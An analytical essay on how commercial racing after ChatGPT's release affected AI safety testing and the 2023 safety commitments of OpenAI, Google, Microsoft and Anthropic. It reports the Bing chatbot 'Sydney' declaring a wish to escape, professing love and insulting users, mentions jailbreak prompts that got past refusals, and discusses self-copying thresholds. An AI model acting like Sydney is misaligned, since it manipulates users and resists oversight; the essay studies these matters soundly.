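OpenAI updated ChatGPT several times in its first three months. Staff collected the worst outputs users had found, such as a song about God's love for rapist priests and code for stealing credit card numbers, and discussed how to prevent each kind. They also used one chatbot to attack another with prompts designed to make it misbehave, then added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data so that it would learn to resist them. A few dozen testers would have struggled to find as many examples as millions of users did.

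But in March 2023 Agarwal said it was still "quite easy" to write prompts that got past the refusals, and Leike wasn't sure the problem would ever go away entirely. The harms also extended beyond a small trial, since ChatGPT had 100 million users in January by some estimates, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023). The Atlantic reported that OpenAI's safety teams wanted to slow down, while the product side wanted to build on the momentum. It also reported that the safety teams struggled to build a tool that would automatically ban people who repeatedly abused the chatbot. OpenAI could have kept the experiment smaller with a waiting list, as it had for GPT-3, and still learned a great deal.

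The second premise also holds only for mistakes that a company can survive and correct. A developer can apologise for an offensive song and retrain the model, but it can't correct its mistake after a release helps someone start a pandemic or a system escapes its control. Iterative deployment is therefore a good way to handle present harms but a risky way to handle the dangers that Altman wrote about in 2015, unless the developer can predict which release will be the first dangerous one. Leike's remark that real safety problems are very hard to anticipate supports the first premise, but it also makes it harder to believe that a developer could predict this.

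#### Did society get more time?

ChatGPT drew attention to AI by letting people try a language model for themselves, and politicians who had ignored the subject began asking about it while the systems were still fairly weak. Without ChatGPT, many people's first experience of a capable chatbot might have been GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than four months later. The strongest argument for the doctrine is that this would have been a bigger shock with less warning.

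ChatGPT's release set off a rush among companies and investors that Heaven called "yet another gold rush." By early February 2023, Microsoft was already building OpenAI's technology into its Office software and its Bing search engine. The chatbot had seemed good enough as a curiosity, but now it was supposed to give people facts. Agarwal said that even a single false statement became a big issue for Microsoft and Google because users expected a search engine to be right. She thought the stakes were "definitely a lot higher" than six months earlier.

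Gradual release gives society time only if the steps stay small and far enough apart, and one company can't ensure that when its rivals respond by speeding up. OpenAI said little about rivals in its argument for gradual release, which is strange given how much its founders had written to each other about Google. The omission is even stranger if fear of Anthropic was one of the reasons for the launch.

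## How competition changed safety practice in 2023

After ChatGPT's success, Google and Microsoft hurried to release chatbots, and employees at both companies said that safety checks suffered. People who worry about racing dynamics had predicted that rivals would cut safety work because each feared losing to a faster competitor. Dario Amodei described the same problem when he compared his decision to hold back Claude to a prisoner's dilemma.

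It is harder to show that competition caused the changes, because technology companies were also laying people off in early 2023 and some of the changes had begun before ChatGPT came out.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race to build the first very powerful AI with a few simple rules:

- Each company has a certain capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum called µ.
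- Each company chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- A company's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The company with the highest score wins.
- The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as it should. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a company gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

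The companies settle at a Nash equilibrium, which means that none of them could do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose that company A has a capability of 0.9 and company B has 0.6, that both know this, and that enmity is 1. A wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.4, and B could beat it by choosing any level below 0.2. B's AI would then cause a disaster more than 80% of the time, but B would still do it, because losing is worth nothing to B. So A cuts its safety to 0.3. Its score is then 0.6, which B can't beat even with no precautions. A wins, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

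The general rule for two companies that know each other's capabilities is:

winner's safety level = (winner's capability − loser's capability) ÷ e

The safety level can't go above 1. If enmity falls to 0.5, A can maintain a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster drops to 40%. B could still win by cutting its own safety level below 0.3, but it would do no better than if it let A win. If enmity stays at 1 and B's capability rises to 0.8, A's safety level falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90% because B is closer to A, not because A's managers have become more reckless.

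The paper also gives formulas for the average risk over all possible capabilities. With µ set to 1, they produce these figures:

| Companies and enmity | Nobody knows any company's capability | Each company knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two companies, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five companies, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

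In this model, risk rises with the number of companies and the enmity between them. Surprisingly, risk is lowest when companies don't know where they stand, because each must allow for the possibility that it would have won anyway, in which case cutting safety would only have added danger. Risk also falls when skill matters more than corner-cutting. If µ doubles to 2, the risk for two fully informed companies with an enmity of 1 falls from 67% to 42%.

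### How well the model fits 2023

Some of the model's assumptions were close to the truth in 2023. Safety checks took time, and executives thought that being first mattered. Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, wrote in an internal email that the first company to launch a product wins in the long term "just because they got started first", sometimes by a matter of weeks. He also called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things that Microsoft could fix later. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times article reprinted by Communications Today, quotes the email.

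ChatGPT also gave every rival much better information about OpenAI's abilities and the public demand for its technology. In the model, that kind of information usually raises the danger.

Other assumptions of the model fit 2023 badly. Nobody won the race that year, and a company that came second could stay in business and try again. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts all the companies equally, but the failures of 2023 mostly hurt the company responsible. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after people noticed a factual mistake in a promotional video for Google's chatbot, Bard, according to BuzzFeed News. The model leaves out this reason for a company to be careful.

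In later models, companies can respond to each other over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises one by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They race indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. The result about hidden capabilities seems to contradict the 2013 finding that ignorance is safer, probably because companies in the older model choose only once and so have no agreement to monitor. Companies that want to slow down together need to see whether the others are slowing down.

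*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also offers a little evidence about how people behave in such a race. Participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved the player one and a half steps and paid more. But each unsafe choice increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

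People chose the unsafe option about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had predicted that they would play more safely at the higher maximum. The prediction that people's general attitude to risk would matter did not hold up either. When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice right after their opponent made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead.

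This matches the usual story about AI companies but only weakly supports it. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. The 338 participants in that analysis also had no colleagues, regulators or reputation to consider.

### Google

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red" in December 2022. In January 2023, Deccan Herald carried a New York Times report that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had returned to review its AI strategy after largely staying away since 2019. According to the report, a panel of senior executives met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products during 2023 and demonstrate a version of its search engine with a chatbot.

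In an internal presentation, Google gave priority to factual accuracy and safety for its search chatbot but set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output rather than prevent it. The presentation listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the technology's main risks, all of which could lead to lawsuits against Google.

Google proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harm, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). The New York Times reported that Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take when releasing AI. Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and promised that OpenAI would accept less and less risk as its models became more powerful.

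Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) describes how the change affected product launches at Google, which scored products in several categories to decide whether they were ready for release. In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who ran the group that upheld the company's AI principles, told her staff that products still had to score 100% on child safety, but that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness (reducing bias).

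Google asked employees to try Bard. One called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third said its scuba diving advice could kill someone. In February 2023 an employee posted an internal message asking Google not to launch Bard because it was "worse than useless". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

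In March two members of Gennai's group submitted a risk evaluation recommending that Google block the release of Bard. People familiar with the matter told the New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. She replied that she had corrected mistakes in the evaluation and listed more risks. By her account, she then passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

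Defending her actions, Gennai told the New York Times that reviewers were not supposed to say whether the launch should go ahead, because Bard was an "experiment". Whatever she did to the document, that label took away the reviewers' say over Bard's release. According to Bloomberg's sources, Google's leaders had decided that the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment. OpenAI's staff had been similarly relaxed about ChatGPT because it was a "research preview".

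In Google's defense, it released Bard gradually, and some employees thought it had done enough testing and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who had worked on Google's earlier chatbot, saw "some positive changes" in the code red. Most of the employees who complained were anonymous, and people who lose an internal argument are more likely to contact reporters. But Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former Google workers, the New York Times interviewed 15 people from Google and Microsoft, and both saw internal documents.

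The timing also suggests that competition played a part, since Google had kept Meena and LaMDA from general release before ChatGPT came out. In a staff meeting recording that the New York Times obtained, Gennai said that Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told executives after ChatGPT's release that AI was "the company priority". Walker asked them to fast-track AI projects, though some executives said they would maintain safety standards.

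### Microsoft

In February 2023, Microsoft launched a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot. Within days, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, that it loved him, and that he was not happily married, as Fortune (2023) recounted. It also insulted and argued with other users. Microsoft quickly restricted the chatbot.

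In 2022, about ten months before Bard's release, ethicists and other staff at Microsoft warned in writing that the company's planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Some thought a search engine was an especially bad place for a system that made things up. Three people involved said that ethics experts working on the chatbot did not get answers about the data OpenAI had used. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that key people had access to the data and that linking the chatbot to search results made it more accurate.

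In mid-March 2023, Microsoft laid off the last members of its Ethics and Society group, which had trained product leaders in responsible design. After the Bing chatbot launched, these employees had recorded worries that people would depend on it too much or mistake it for a person. Microsoft had already moved most of the group to other teams in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so the layoffs may have had less to do with competition or criticism than their timing suggests. Crampton said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics.

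Microsoft had also started to hurry before ChatGPT's release. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, saw OpenAI's newest model in the summer of 2022 and pushed every product team to adopt AI. He seems to have seen a chance to overtake Google, which was defending a business worth $149 billion. ChatGPT mainly gave Microsoft a reason to expect that a chatbot would be popular.

#### The release in India

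Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful models before release. Microsoft says the two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021, well before regulators asked for anything similar, and used them on GPT-4.

In 2022, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, described the episode at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports her saying that the model did not pose a huge risk, but that companies needed to set strong precedents and follow their safety procedures reliably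 as the technology became more powerful.

Microsoft's statement and Campbell's testimony can both be true, since the board could have reviewed GPT-4 after the test in India. But a review before release is of limited use if one partner can skip it. The test may also have taken place before ChatGPT's release, so it is better evidence of Microsoft's impatience than of a reaction to ChatGPT.

Microsoft could at least have learned from the test. Fortune reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the chatbot's disturbing behaviour months before Roose did. If so, Microsoft either missed the warning or launched anyway. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not initially disclosing the test in India or its findings, since transparency was one of the company's own AI principles, but acknowledged that Microsoft had long been a leader in AI safety and ethics. OpenAI's argument for releasing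 systems step by step depends on companies learning from each step, which seems not to have happened here.

The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had also urged Microsoft to move slowly on putting an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing. Although Microsoft needed OpenAI's model, OpenAI was in a poor position to insist because it needed Microsoft's money and computers.

### OpenAI and GPT-4

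OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that it had spent eight months before launch on safety research, risk assessment and changes to the model. It hired more than 50 outside experts to look for dangers, including in cybersecurity and biology. This work was much more thorough than the "limited evaluations" that had preceded ChatGPT.

The system card also covers what OpenAI called acceleration risk. OpenAI worried that releasing GPT-4 could contribute to racing, lower safety standards and speed up AI development, and it gave this as one reason for the eight months of work. Forecasters it consulted predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would reduce this risk.

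OpenAI did not wait another six months. It had asked a good question and published the answer even though it was inconvenient, which few companies would do. But OpenAI knew its release might speed up a race and went ahead, so it can't later claim that the race took it by surprise. It had also released ChatGPT in the middle of those eight months, and Microsoft had put an early version of GPT-4 into Bing, giving the public access to the model about five weeks before OpenAI published its account of the dangers.

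Campbell testified that OpenAI focused less on research and more on commercial products during her years there. By 2024 she was on its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, including the risk that a few companies would become too powerful. At the end of that year, OpenAI told her it was dissolving the team. The Mendocino Voice reported that she could have looked for another job at the company but saw no openings for the work she wanted to do, so she left.

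Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she accepted that building AGI would probably take a lot of money, and gave her "speculative opinion" that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's company. She did not concede that commercial products were necessary for OpenAI's mission.

Her description of the change is credible, because OpenAI had gone from no product to one with an estimated 100 million users. It is less clear that competition caused the change, since a company that suddenly had so many customers would have become more commercial even without rivals. Competition probably affected how quickly it happened, because OpenAI had to keep raising money while Google and Anthropic were trying to catch up.

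### Less time for testing

If competition was squeezing safety work, one would expect companies to allow less time for testing before a release. OpenAI has the longest public record:

| Model | Release | Reported time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Eight months | Safety research, risk assessment and changes to the model |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About a week | The main tests for catastrophic risk |
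| o3 | April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers | Safety evaluations by staff and outside groups |

The figure for GPT-4o comes from a July 2024 Washington Post report based on accounts from people familiar with the launch. OpenAI had committed to a launch date in May, and employees told the newspaper that the company planned the launch party before it knew the results of the safety tests. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it admitted that the launch was stressful for the people involved.

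An OpenAI representative said in the Sun Journal that he had realised time would be tight. He and other leaders, including Mira Murati, therefore agreed in April that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team practised beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

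The fallback plan was a real precaution, because a bad result could change what OpenAI released without delaying the launch. But OpenAI still had to fit the tests around a fixed launch date. A careful company would normally schedule the launch around the tests, especially when nobody knows in advance how long it will take to understand an alarming result.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to evaluate o3, a model designed to reason through problems before answering, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the shorter time. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months in. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

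The eight-month and one-week figures measure different things. The eight months included training GPT-4 to behave better, while the week for GPT-4o covered only one set of tests near the end. More than 100 outside testers tried various versions of GPT-4o, starting about two months before launch. GPT-4 was also a larger and less predictable advance than GPT-4o, and OpenAI had since learned how to test models faster.

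Even after allowing for this, OpenAI seems to have cut testing time. The Financial Times compared only the time given to testers and still found that it fell from months to days. Automation can speed up a test that someone has already designed, but it helps less in discovering dangers nobody has thought to test for, and there were more of these to discover as models became more capable. In early 2023, Altman promised to accept less risk with more powerful models, which would suggest longer tests, or at least better reasons for shortening them.

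### A race to the top

Anthropic has argued that competition can also improve safety. When it published its safety framework in September 2023, it hoped that other developers would adopt similar policies and create a "race to the top", in which companies compete to solve safety problems. If one company wins customers, recruits or praise for a good practice, the others have a reason to copy it. In May 2023, Pichai wrote in the Financial Times that building AI responsibly was "the only race that really matters", as PYMNTS reported.

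Someone who compared only the amount of safety work in 2022 and 2023 could reasonably conclude that competition had done no harm. System cards became a common way to report on new models, and companies brought in more outside testers. OpenAI did more safety work before releasing GPT-4 than any of the companies had done before a release in 2019. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites this exercise as an example of useful cooperation between rivals.

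But companies also had much more to test, and a published document doesn't prove that they tested in time. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card in August 2024, about three months after people started using the model. A larger ethics team doesn't prove that products were reviewed, either. Google promised in 2021 to double its team studying AI ethics, yet two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary for most products.

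A race to the top also works only if people reward safety. Yann LeCun of Meta complained in January 2023 that the company's chatbot, BlenderBot, had been boring "because it was made safe". For example, BlenderBot changed the subject when users mentioned religion, while ChatGPT would discuss the Quran or write a prayer for a rabbi. Meta employees were meanwhile circulating memos that urged the company to approve AI products faster, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Some of ChatGPT's advantage came from better technology, and not every refusal makes a chatbot safer, but Meta's staff had reason to conclude that users preferred a less cautious product.

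Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, offers a way to reconcile the evidence. Competition encourages companies to fix faults that customers notice, such as a chatbot inventing facts, because those faults lose them business. It doesn't reward research on rare catastrophes in the same way, because customers can't tell which company has made one slightly less likely. A start-up that may run out of money will also worry more about falling behind this year than about a disaster that may never happen.

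Trout works for a company that underwrites insurance for AI and argues for making such insurance compulsory, so he has an interest in finding that the market fails. But his distinction between ordinary product safety and catastrophic risk fits what happened. Companies soon made chatbots less erratic than Bing's had been in February 2023, while the reports of rushed work at OpenAI concerned tests for catastrophic risk. On this view, competition could lead the same company to raise its standards for ordinary product safety and lower them for catastrophic risk.

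### Layoffs, earlier neglect and more users

Alphabet cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023, after a hiring spree during the pandemic and amid worries about the economy. Its responsible AI team lost at least three people, including the head of governance and programmes. Losing three people in a cut that large is not good evidence that Google singled out its safety staff. But Pichai wrote that the layoffs would match the company's people to its highest priorities, which suggests that competition over AI affected who stayed. Elon Musk disbanded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, though Twitter was not competing to build chatbots.

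Google's ethics researchers had also been unhappy for years. The company had pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, by February 2021. One former employee said that managers discouraged work on fairness because it got in the way of "real work", and that this affected the employee's performance review. In January 2022 Google refused to let the researcher El Mahdi El Mhamdi publish a paper warning that the largest models were vulnerable to attack and a threat to privacy. These events happened before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the release can't have caused them.

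Companies also had more public failures in 2023 than in 2021 because they had more users, even where they were no less careful. A fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 would rarely come up in a trial with a few hundred people, but constantly among 100 million. This doesn't excuse the companies, since a company that expects a much larger audience ought to test more.

Gebru said that Google had been slow to release its AI because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation, and that the risk made more sense once ChatGPT threatened its main business. In her account, the people who warned about harm had never had any power. "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting," she said.

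She may be too harsh on the people who turned down Meena over safety and fairness. But her account explains why Google's standards could change within a few weeks of ChatGPT's release, even though nobody had found that chatbots were safer than Google had thought.

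## The promises of 2023 and what prompted them

While Google and Microsoft were rushing to release chatbots in 2023, the frontier developers were also making promises about safety. Between May and December, their leaders signed a warning about the risk of extinction from AI, agreed to eight commitments at the White House, and published policies under which a company would stop training a model it couldn't handle safely.

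Critics see these promises as a reaction to public alarm and government pressure. Whether the critics are right depends partly on what the companies promised, which was often less than the headlines suggested.

### How to grade a promise

A commitment is a public statement of what a company will or won't do, clear enough that others can hold the company to it. Its value depends on four things:

- Specificity: an outsider can tell whether the company has broken it. OpenAI's promise of computing power for its Superalignment team at least included a number.
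- Trigger: a stated event obliges the company to act, so managers can't keep saying that the time hasn't come.
- Checking: someone other than the managers who made the promise finds out whether they kept it.
- Cost of a breach: the company loses something if it fails, such as money, a court case or its reputation.

A promise can do well on one of these and badly on the others. For example, OpenAI's 2018 Charter named a trigger for helping a rival but left OpenAI to judge whether the trigger had occurred.

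### Two statements in May

On 30 May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), executives from Microsoft also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. The statement is evidence of what the signatories were willing to say they believed, but it contains no promise. It didn't specify who should reduce the risk or how, so they could train larger models without breaking their word.

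Eight days earlier, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which is longer but commits the company to little more. They thought AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capabilities grow each year. They also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the authority to inspect the most powerful AI systems, require audits and restrict their release.

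Nearly all of this was about what governments or the whole industry might do. The essay noted that companies "could voluntarily agree" to start following such an agency's likely rules, but OpenAI didn't say that it would. It also wanted no licences or audits for models well below the danger level, and thought the risks of existing systems were in line with those of other internet technologies. So OpenAI was asking for strict control of systems that nobody had built, but not of ChatGPT. This was consistent with mainly fearing superintelligence, but it also committed OpenAI to very little.

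### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to:

1. have their own staff and outsiders red-team new models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking, self-copying and bias;
2. share information about risks with governments and each other, through a forum or something similar;
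3. protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. develop ways for people to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on new models' abilities, limits and safety tests;
7. give priority to research on bias, privacy and other risks to society;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

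VOA's *AI Firms Strike Deal With White House on Safety Guidelines* (2023) reported that President Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete". Some of them were, such as the commitment to pay people for reporting flaws, which a company either does or doesn't do. But the promise to "prioritize" research on societal risks is too vague to break, and the last commitment describes what the companies hoped to sell.

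The details weakened the commitments further. Those that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. That excluded the chatbots that had caused the alarm, and it let a company release its own best model without the promised tests if the model was slightly weaker than GPT-4. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that when eight more companies signed in September, the wording changed to cover any model more powerful than its developer's previous best.

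The labelling commitment left out text, which was all ChatGPT produced when it launched. It also had no deadline and applied only to systems a company introduced after developing a watermark.

The biggest gap was in the first commitment, in which the companies promised to look for dangers but not to withhold a model if they found one. A developer could learn that its new model helped people make a biological weapon, publish a report about this, and release the model anyway without breaking any of the eight commitments.

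The commitments didn't say who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, as the Associated Press pointed out in Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023). Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, promised to use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce them, but added that legislation was needed, according to Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023). Wang and colleagues also observe that only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything about their conduct. A company could therefore break the others without outsiders finding out.

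According to *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit for discussing and working on AI safety, after they signed the commitments. This gave them the forum that the second commitment called for. Membership is easy to verify, but it doesn't restrict what a company can release.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

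On 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published a policy that went much further, because it set out what the company would do if its tests found a danger. It covered catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Anthropic borrowed the basic idea for its AI Safety Levels (ASL) from the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. A chess program is at ASL-1. Anthropic placed its own Claude 2 at ASL-2, which covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities, but whose abilities are too unreliable to be much use or offer no more than a search engine does. It also defined the next level, ASL-3, and promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model.

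The policy works like this:

1. Capability tested: Anthropic checks whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, starting with biological weapons. It also checks whether the model could copy itself and keep itself running without human help.
2. Threshold: a model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeds at half of a set of tasks that test its ability to operate alone.
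3. Safeguard required: before training such a model, Anthropic must make its weights very hard for criminals or terrorists to steal, and costly even for a state. Before anyone uses the model, world-class experts must spend dozens of hours on each kind of danger trying to get seriously harmful help from it, and fail.
4. If the safeguard is missing: Anthropic pauses training or delays the release. If a model has already passed the threshold during training, Anthropic locks down the weights and considers deleting them.

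Anthropic promised to run the tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute". This measure combines computing power with improvements in technique, so doubling both the computing power and the efficiency of the training method would count as a fourfold increase.

The company also tried to set its tests to trigger early, at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Suppose danger begins at 600 units, so the tests trigger at 100. A model at 99 units just avoids triggering them. Its next tests come at 396 units, which is past 100 but still short of 600. The arithmetic is sound, but the method works only if Anthropic can estimate where the danger begins, and the company admitted that nobody could yet put a firm upper limit on what a model can do.

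When Anthropic announced the policy, it contrasted its promise not to release a model that failed red-teaming with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming", a fair description of what it had signed in July. It also refused to excuse its own models on the grounds that other companies' models were equally dangerous. OpenAI's staff had used that kind of comparison to judge ChatGPT ten months earlier.

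Anthropic still judged its own tests. If it decided that a test had been too cautious, it could write a new one and resume training, but only after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust and updating the policy with the board's approval. A designated officer would report to the board and the Trust every quarter, including on any failures. The policy also allowed Anthropic to loosen its limits substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. This exception is a narrow version of Altman's 2015 argument for starting OpenAI.

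Anthropic can rewrite the promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), so they are only as strong as its reluctance to change them. The policy had reached version 3.1 by April 2026.

Companies also published safety policies for the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* repeated the company's commitment to pause, which it described as unilateral, and added that the company would like all frontier developers to adopt similar policies. The document presented the September promise to governments but added little to it.

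### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its framework on 18 December 2023. Under it, OpenAI tests its models for four kinds of capability: hacking, persuasion, acting autonomously, and helping to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It scores each as low, medium, high or critical, and the highest of the four scores determines what the company may do. OpenAI promised to repeat the tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled, so it promised more frequent testing than Anthropic did.

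OpenAI scores each model twice. The score before safeguards determines how well the company must guard the model against theft. The score after safeguards determines whether OpenAI can release it. For weapons, the levels are roughly these:

| Score | What the model can do | What OpenAI may do if this is the score after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Help no more than a textbook or search engine would | Release it |
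| Medium | Help experts to create a known threat | Release it |
| High | Help someone with basic training to create a known threat, or an expert to develop a new one | Develop it further, but not release it |
| Critical | Help anyone to create a known threat, or an expert to develop a new and highly dangerous one | Only work that makes it safer |

Without the safeguards, OpenAI had to withhold a model that scored "high" and stop increasing the capabilities of one that scored "critical". But it could lower a score in several ways, including by giving the model only to trusted users. It also defined deployment as release outside the company, so its own staff could presumably use a model that was too dangerous for customers. Anthropic's policy also covered internal use.

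The blogger thezvi was pleased that OpenAI's framework existed, but thought it vague in places and its critical thresholds too high. For example, a model reaches the critical threshold for autonomy if it can copy itself out of OpenAI's computers under current security. By the time OpenAI has confirmed this, stopping development may come too late. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also favored lower thresholds, but praised OpenAI for deciding in advance what each test result would mean. Deciding in advance is the main strength of both companies' frameworks, because a manager with a launch date is badly placed to judge how much danger is acceptable.

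OpenAI set up a Safety Advisory Group to weigh the evidence, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, would appoint its members and could make decisions without it. The board would automatically get monthly reports and could reverse his decisions. In principle, this addressed Helen Toner's complaint that directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. It also gave the board formal power over releases, only a month after staff had forced the board to take Altman back.

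### The promises graded

| Promise | Specific? | Trigger | Who checks | Cost of a breach | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement (May) | No action named | None | Nobody | None | Not a promise |
| OpenAI's superintelligence essay (May) | Mostly proposals for others | None that binds OpenAI | Nobody, until an international agency exists | None | Barely a promise |
| Eight White House commitments (July) | Some are | Mainly the release of a model above the existing frontier | Nobody named | Bad publicity and a better case for legislation | Weak |
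| Frontier Model Forum (July) | A body to meet in, with no limits on members' models | None | The members | Slight embarrassment | Weak |
| Anthropic's scaling policy (September) | Yes for ASL-3, no for higher levels | Test results at set intervals | An Anthropic officer, who reports to the board and trust | Bad publicity, and trouble with the directors | Fairly strong |
| Anthropic's Bletchley policy (autumn) | Repeats the September policy | The same | The same | Slightly more embarrassment, since governments were the audience | Adds little |
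| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (December) | Yes, though some levels are speculative | Scores on tests | Independent auditors, as often as OpenAI chooses, and the board | Bad publicity, and the board may step in | Fairly strong |

None of these promises gets the highest rating, because no court could enforce them and each company could change its own policy. The frameworks still did better than the White House commitments, even though the president had announced the commitments and only the companies backed the frameworks.

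### Were the companies only reacting?

The argument that outside pressure prompted the 2023 promises has three premises: the promises followed public alarm and requests from governments, nothing comparable existed before, and the companies would never have made them without the pressure.

#### The order of events

The order of events mostly supports the first premise. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking for a six-month pause. Musk and many others working in AI signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), but no frontier developer announced a pause.

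If the developers had agreed to the six-month pause, it would have ended in September, the month Anthropic published its own plan for pausing. Anthropic's pause would start if a test found a danger and end when the safeguards were ready. A company can more easily accept a pause that may never happen. Anthropic's version also makes more sense than a fixed period, which could end with the problem unsolved.

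On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials, including the national security adviser (White House, 2023), met Altman, Amodei, Pichai and Nadella. Harris said afterwards that companies had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" to make their products safe, according to WilmerHale's *White House Announces Initiatives to Promote “Responsible” AI Innovation* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that the administration was also about to announce that leading developers would let the public test their systems at a hacker convention in August.

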